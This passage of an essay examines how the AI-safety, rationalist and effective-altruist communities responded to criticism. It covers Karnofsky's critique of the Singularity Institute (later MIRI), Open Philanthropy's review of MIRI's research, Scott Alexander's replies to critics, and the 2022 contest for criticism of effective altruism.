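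He also doubted that the institute was competent. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational but had few achievements to show for it. When other people disagreed with them, they often seemed to assume it was because those people were less rational. They published little research. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget. Karnofsky concluded that donors would probably do more for the institute's mission by withholding their money.

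Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. This is the version of the case for AI safety that most resembles Pascal's wager. Karnofsky rejected it, and noted that the institute's most prominent figures did too.

### Who changed, and about what

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and said he generally agreed that each complaint was either correct or one the institute had not clearly answered in writing. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that the institute was already undergoing "comprehensive changes". Two former employees had stolen the money, and the institute had won court judgments requiring them to repay it. At least three staff members now checked the accounts.

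Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply, and Muehlhauser sent him just under 14,000. In the comments on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a reader said a friend was alarmed that no outside accountant audited the institute. Muehlhauser answered that he was interviewing bookkeepers so that an accountant could audit it later. In 2013 the institute changed its name to MIRI and made technical research its main work.

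Karnofsky's critique can't explain all of these changes, since Muehlhauser said he had started to fix the organisation before it appeared. But Karnofsky later confirmed that MIRI had dealt with some of his complaints.

The institute conceded far less on the three objections. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser replied that tools had hidden dangers, and that building one safely would take the same expertise as building a safe agent. Muehlhauser added that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent, because agents are more powerful. Someone who showed the reply to a group of sceptics reported that one of them took most of it to mean "yes we are bad but we will improve". That was a fair reading of what the institute said about its management, but it went on defending its theory.

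Later events have supported each side on one point. Companies now sell AI agents that act on their users' behalf, much as Muehlhauser feared. But Karnofsky seems to have been right that theory written so early might not fit the machines people eventually built. In 2016 a group of technical advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's main line of research was especially unlikely to help if powerful AI came within 20 years from deep learning, the method behind today's models.

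By then Karnofsky had changed his mind about the danger. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), his long account of the change, explains that he had been sceptical because few experts endorsed the institute's ideas. He had assumed that the experts had a strong argument against those ideas that they hadn't bothered to publish, probably the one about tools.

After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked in AI, and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger from AI but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, but it received a great deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no researcher use the argument about tools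 against the book. After a conference in early 2015, he decided that the hidden rebuttal did not exist.

This is an unusually good record of a change of mind, because Karnofsky had a definite expectation, looked for evidence, and published the result when he was wrong. But he had mainly learned that the experts had no rebuttal, which is weaker than learning that the institute was right, because most of them had hardly thought about the issue.

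He also decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that in future he would give less weight to a lack of expert support and more to arguments that interested effective altruists. This could make his next mistake harder to correct, because if nobody outside the movement counts as an expert, an outsider's doubts can't count for much. In a shorter summary, *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) called effective altruists the closest thing his organisation had to a "peer group". He did admit that his new views might be as flawed as his old ones.

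Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. In an interview recorded in July 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but he put the odds of a good outcome at roughly even (*Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*).

### A funder's harsh review

The advisers who doubted MIRI's research in 2016 were working for Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then ran. MIRI chose five of its best recent results for review. Four technical advisers and eight academics reviewed the work, and an Open Philanthropy staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might have produced as much in one to three years.

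Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It also published many of the reviews of MIRI's research, without the reviewers' names, so outsiders can check much of the evidence behind the decision.

MIRI predicted the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. That may have been true, and MIRI was candid to say it beforehand. But anyone who accepts the prediction has little reason to think worse of the research after a bad review. The reviewer of one paper was impressed, which suggests that good work could impress reviewers even with limited discussion.

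The verdict limited MIRI's funding only briefly. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), the next grant was $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. This was not far below the amount Open Philanthropy had turned down.

The review assessed whether MIRI's work was likely to prevent an AI catastrophe, but not whether a catastrophe was likely. Commissioning it therefore doesn't rebut the comparison to religion, since a church could also commission an honest report on its missionaries without examining whether God exists.

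### "We've noticed the skulls"

In a 2017 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, Tyler Cowen said that he read and enjoyed the rationalists' blogs, but would approve of them more if they called themselves "the irrationality community". He thought they were another kind of religion, with its own ethos, and saw nothing wrong with that, but he objected to the idea that they had "the true, objective vantage point".

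In *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017), published on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander compared critics of the rationalists to somebody who has never read any economics and complains that economists think everyone is perfectly rational. Economists know that complaint, he wrote, and probably invented it. He argued that people who attack rationalists for having faith in reason or despising expertise are likewise repeating what rationalists have long said to one another. The skulls in the title are those of earlier movements that tried to remake the world by reason. Alexander wrote that rationalists had noticed these failures and were trying to do the opposite.

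As evidence, Alexander pointed to his reviews of books on how several of those movements went wrong. He also noted that about 20% of the people over 30 in a recent survey of the community had doctorates, and that many members published lists of their mistakes. He expected rationalists to make "horrendous mistakes" too, but new ones.

The first commenter accused Alexander of attacking a straw man. The writer Will Wilkinson, for example, had made a different criticism, which the commenter took to be that getting the right answer to everything is usually the wrong goal. Alexander replied that he had answered Wilkinson directly on Twitter, and that people did make the weak criticisms, one of them with a picture of Spock. That is a fair defence of the essay, but the essay doesn't answer Cowen either, because someone who has studied failed movements can still mistake his own point of view for a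 neutral one.

Another commenter made a more useful version of the religion charge, arguing that if a group has a strong and cohesive subculture, its strange claims probably come from its customs and not from universal reason. Alexander's only direct answer to the charge was that rationalists aren't a religion "any more than everything else is", which doesn't address this argument.

A third commenter, defending Alexander, distinguished between what rationalists do and what they have discussed. That distinction also counts against Alexander's essay. Yudkowsky had warned about cults in 2007, but rationalist groups still made the old mistakes of overwork, secrecy and deference to a founder's theory. Leverage was still operating when Alexander wrote the essay, and Jessica Taylor had her breakdown at MIRI that year.

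Alexander had acknowledged that people can't avoid some old mistakes just by knowing about them. He compared these mistakes to Hofstadter's Law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's Law. This is a large concession, because if cultishness is a mistake of that kind, rationalists' awareness of it gives them little protection.

### Prizes for critics

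In 2022 effective altruists offered $100,000 for critical work on the movement's ideas and organisations, in a contest open to people outside the movement (*Announcing a contest*). The organisers received 341 entries and eventually awarded $120,000 to 31 of them.

Alex Bates won the largest award, $25,000, for two entries. Bates had rebuilt the model that GiveWell uses to compare charities and found that it didn't account enough for uncertainty. Some judges doubted that GiveWell's recommendations should change as a result. But GiveWell soon announced its own contest for improving the model.

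Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for an entry closer to the dispute about AI. She examined an influential report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates when transformative AI will arrive, partly from the amount of computation evolution needed to produce intelligence. Lin pointed out that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible AI designs that contains a good enough one and is small enough to search. If she is right, one of the report's main upper limits on the date is unreliable. Her criticism was about when such AI will arrive and did not address whether it will be dangerous.

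In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022), Zvi Mowshowitz praised the organisers for paying for public criticism, but asked readers to notice what they had announced they would not reward. He won $1,000 for the piece. Another reader later reviewed the 31 winners and found only four that might make a member think less of effective altruism as a whole.

Alexander worried instead that movements are too fond of sweeping criticism. In Astral Codex Ten's *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022), he described a psychiatrists' conference where speakers in session after session accused the profession of racism and other deep structural faults. The psychiatrists welcomed the accusations, and he thought they changed little. He contrasted them with a critique by Nuño Sempere, who estimated that the $200 million Open Philanthropy had spent on criminal-justice reform did less good than its other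 grants.

| | Sempere's criticism | "We are all more interconnected than we think" |
|---|---|---|
| Could a reader have guessed the conclusion beforehand? | No | Yes |
| Does anyone in particular lose status? | Yes | No |
| What should people do about it? | Stop funding the programme | Unclear |

Alexander compared this to physics. The most important evidence against Newton's theory of gravity was an error of about forty arc-seconds a century in its prediction of Mercury's orbit, not a feeling that the theory was inelegant.

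He said in a follow-up on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) that he had expected somebody to argue the reverse, that organisations accept specific criticism to fend off deeper criticism. Mowshowitz had then written something close to that. They could both be right, because a group may welcome whichever criticism disrupts it least. Sempere's entry won $5,000, but Open Philanthropy had already ended the programme.

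### How self-criticism can protect a belief

All this openness might make a mistaken group harder to correct. If an outsider objects that the argument for AI catastrophe has a weak step, members may remember a long discussion of that step and assume somebody dealt with it, even if they forget how the discussion ended or it never reached a conclusion. The outsider then seems badly informed, so members pay less attention to the next objection too. They also grow more confident, because they think a belief that has been through so much criticism must be sturdy. After enough years, they have heard almost every objection before and may dismiss even the best ones, whether or not anybody ever answered them.

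A debate should make members more confident in a belief only if the belief fared better than they would expect if it were false. Members make a mistake when they count discussions instead of looking at their results.

The physicist Michael Nielsen, who won $5,000 in the 2022 contest, described a related habit that he called "EA judo". Effective altruists respond to an outsider who shows they are doing something badly by saying that doing it better would be more effective, so the critic has helped their cause. This is a good way to improve a charity, but it also means that no criticism of what the movement does can count against the movement itself.

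Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has had friends among the rationalists for nearly twenty years, makes a version of the complaint in *EA Safety* (2026). He thinks they are practised at expressing doubt "within a model" but uncomfortable with doubt about the model itself. In his view, they will readily say 60% instead of 80% but seldom ask whether they have framed the problem correctly.

The difference can be large. Suppose a researcher's model gives a 30% chance of catastrophe, and she would say 1% if she thought the model was wrong. If she is 95% sure of the model, her overall estimate should be

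0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 1% = 28.6%

Lowering the model's figure from 30% to 25% reduces her estimate to 23.8%. If she keeps the 30% but becomes only 50% sure of the model, her estimate falls to 15.5%.

Rao would probably dislike this calculation, because he thinks some doubts can't be expressed in numbers. Another moral tradition may reject the whole project of ranking the world's problems. He has a good point about priorities, but a weaker one about predictions. People with different values can disagree about how much extinction matters, but whether AI will kill everyone doesn't depend on their values. Lin's prize is also a small piece of evidence against him, since the judges rewarded her for questioning a model and not just its output.

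*Doing EA Better* is some of the best evidence that open forums can miss important doubts. About ten effective altruists wrote it together and published it after the collapse of FTX. Some had been worried since 2017. Each had reached most of the criticisms alone, thought that few others shared them, and learned otherwise only by talking to each other. The talks that led to the post took place in the summer of 2022, when the movement had a forum with a tag for criticism and was offering $100,000 in prizes for it.

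In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the field's epistemic culture, meaning its shared ways of producing and judging knowledge. They argued that building a community and producing knowledge reinforce each other in the field, including through web forums and prize competitions. On their account, a criticism contest can also recruit people and teach entrants which arguments the community takes seriously. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how open the community is, though the winning criticisms may still be right.

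### Critics who reject the goal

Émile Torres once belonged to the circle of researchers who study threats to humanity's survival, and now attacks it. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) argues that the field's traditional aims are themselves "pro-extinctionist". Bostrom defined an existential risk to include anything that would prevent humanity from reaching a magnificent future, which Torres takes to be a universe full of digital posthumans. By that definition, never building superintelligence would also be a catastrophe, and a "safe" AI would be one that delivers the posthuman future, whether or not ordinary people want it.

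Effective altruists can't treat this criticism as advice on reaching their goal more efficiently, because Torres doesn't want them to reach it. Torres is right that a reassuring word like "safety" can hide a disagreement about what people are trying to save. But someone who has no interest in digital posthumans can still want AI not to kill everyone. Hubinger's 10% was an estimate of the chance that it will, and it could be accurate even if Bostrom's hopes for the future are repellent.

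Duncan worries more about who checks the work than about the goal. He argues that former members of one subculture staff the AI companies, the safety institutes and the foundations that decide what "AI safety" means, and that friendships, marriages and feuds connect these organisations. The reviewers, the people they review and the people who fund both may all know one another.

Paul Christiano, one of the four technical advisers on Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, had collaborated with MIRI, although the organisers left older work out of the review partly to limit that conflict. Another adviser, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. Karnofsky took part in the decision and now works at Anthropic, and his wife is its president, as 80,000 Hours told its listeners. 80,000 Hours also disclosed that its own largest funder was Open Philanthropy.

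These people knew one another and still gave a harsh verdict, so close ties don't always make reviewers lenient. The eight outside academics were mostly unimpressed too. But Open Philanthropy wanted their help only in judging how much progress MIRI had made. It relied on its own advisers and staff to judge whether the research would make AI less dangerous. Duncan's complaint is strongest there, because only insiders judged the question that mattered most to the public.

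### What criticism altered

Defenders of the movement can point to real changes. They are easier to assess when sorted by what changed.

| Criticism | What followed | What it altered |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky on the institute's management, 2012 | Better financial controls and a stronger focus on research | Conduct |
| Karnofsky on tools and agents, 2012 | The institute defended its view, and Karnofsky later gave up much of his | The critic's conclusions |
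| Open Philanthropy on MIRI's research, 2016 | A smaller grant, then a much larger one | Conduct, briefly |
| Cowen on the rationalists as a religion, 2017 | Alexander's essay | Tone, at most |
| Bates on GiveWell's model, 2022 | GiveWell's own contest | Conduct |

The organisations changed how they worked more readily than what they believed. That isn't necessarily a fault, since their beliefs may have been right even if their working practices were flawed. But only Karnofsky clearly changed his mind about AI, and his views moved closer to the movement's.

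Karnofsky may have come to accept the case because fair-minded sceptics who study it for long enough usually do, or because he had moved to San Francisco and made friends there. The 2022 forecasting tournament is a rough comparison, because the superforecasters argued with worried experts for months without joining their circle, and hardly changed their minds. But they had less time than Karnofsky, and they badly underestimated AI progress. A better test would be to pay several sceptics to study the question for a year, half of them in Berkeley and half far away from it.

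The field contains more disagreement than the word "religion" suggests. Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI gave an unusually high probability to catastrophe, and that MIRI's manner had put some mainstream researchers off the subject. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly because it wanted a range of thinking in the field. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky still disagree about whether humanity's chances are tiny or roughly even. These are large differences, but everyone in that argument thinks the danger is serious. People who stop believing this may leave, which would make the remaining agreement look more impressive than it is.

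Some critics also have their own interests. Johnston looked at which accounts were spreading the attacks on AI safety after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest belonged to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups with ties to the AI industry, such as Leading the Future. Others had no known connection to the industry, and a few were on the left. Johnston grants that the safety groups are also well funded and deserve scepticism for it.

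This is a good reason not to treat a wave of hostile posts as evidence of independent public doubt. It doesn't show that the posts are wrong, just as Open Philanthropy's money doesn't show that AI is harmless. The campaign could even make the community worse at listening, because seeing a lobbying group repeat a criticism gives members an easy excuse to ignore it. Rao and Duncan published their essays in the same fortnight as much of that campaign, so a hurried reader could easily mistake them for part of it.
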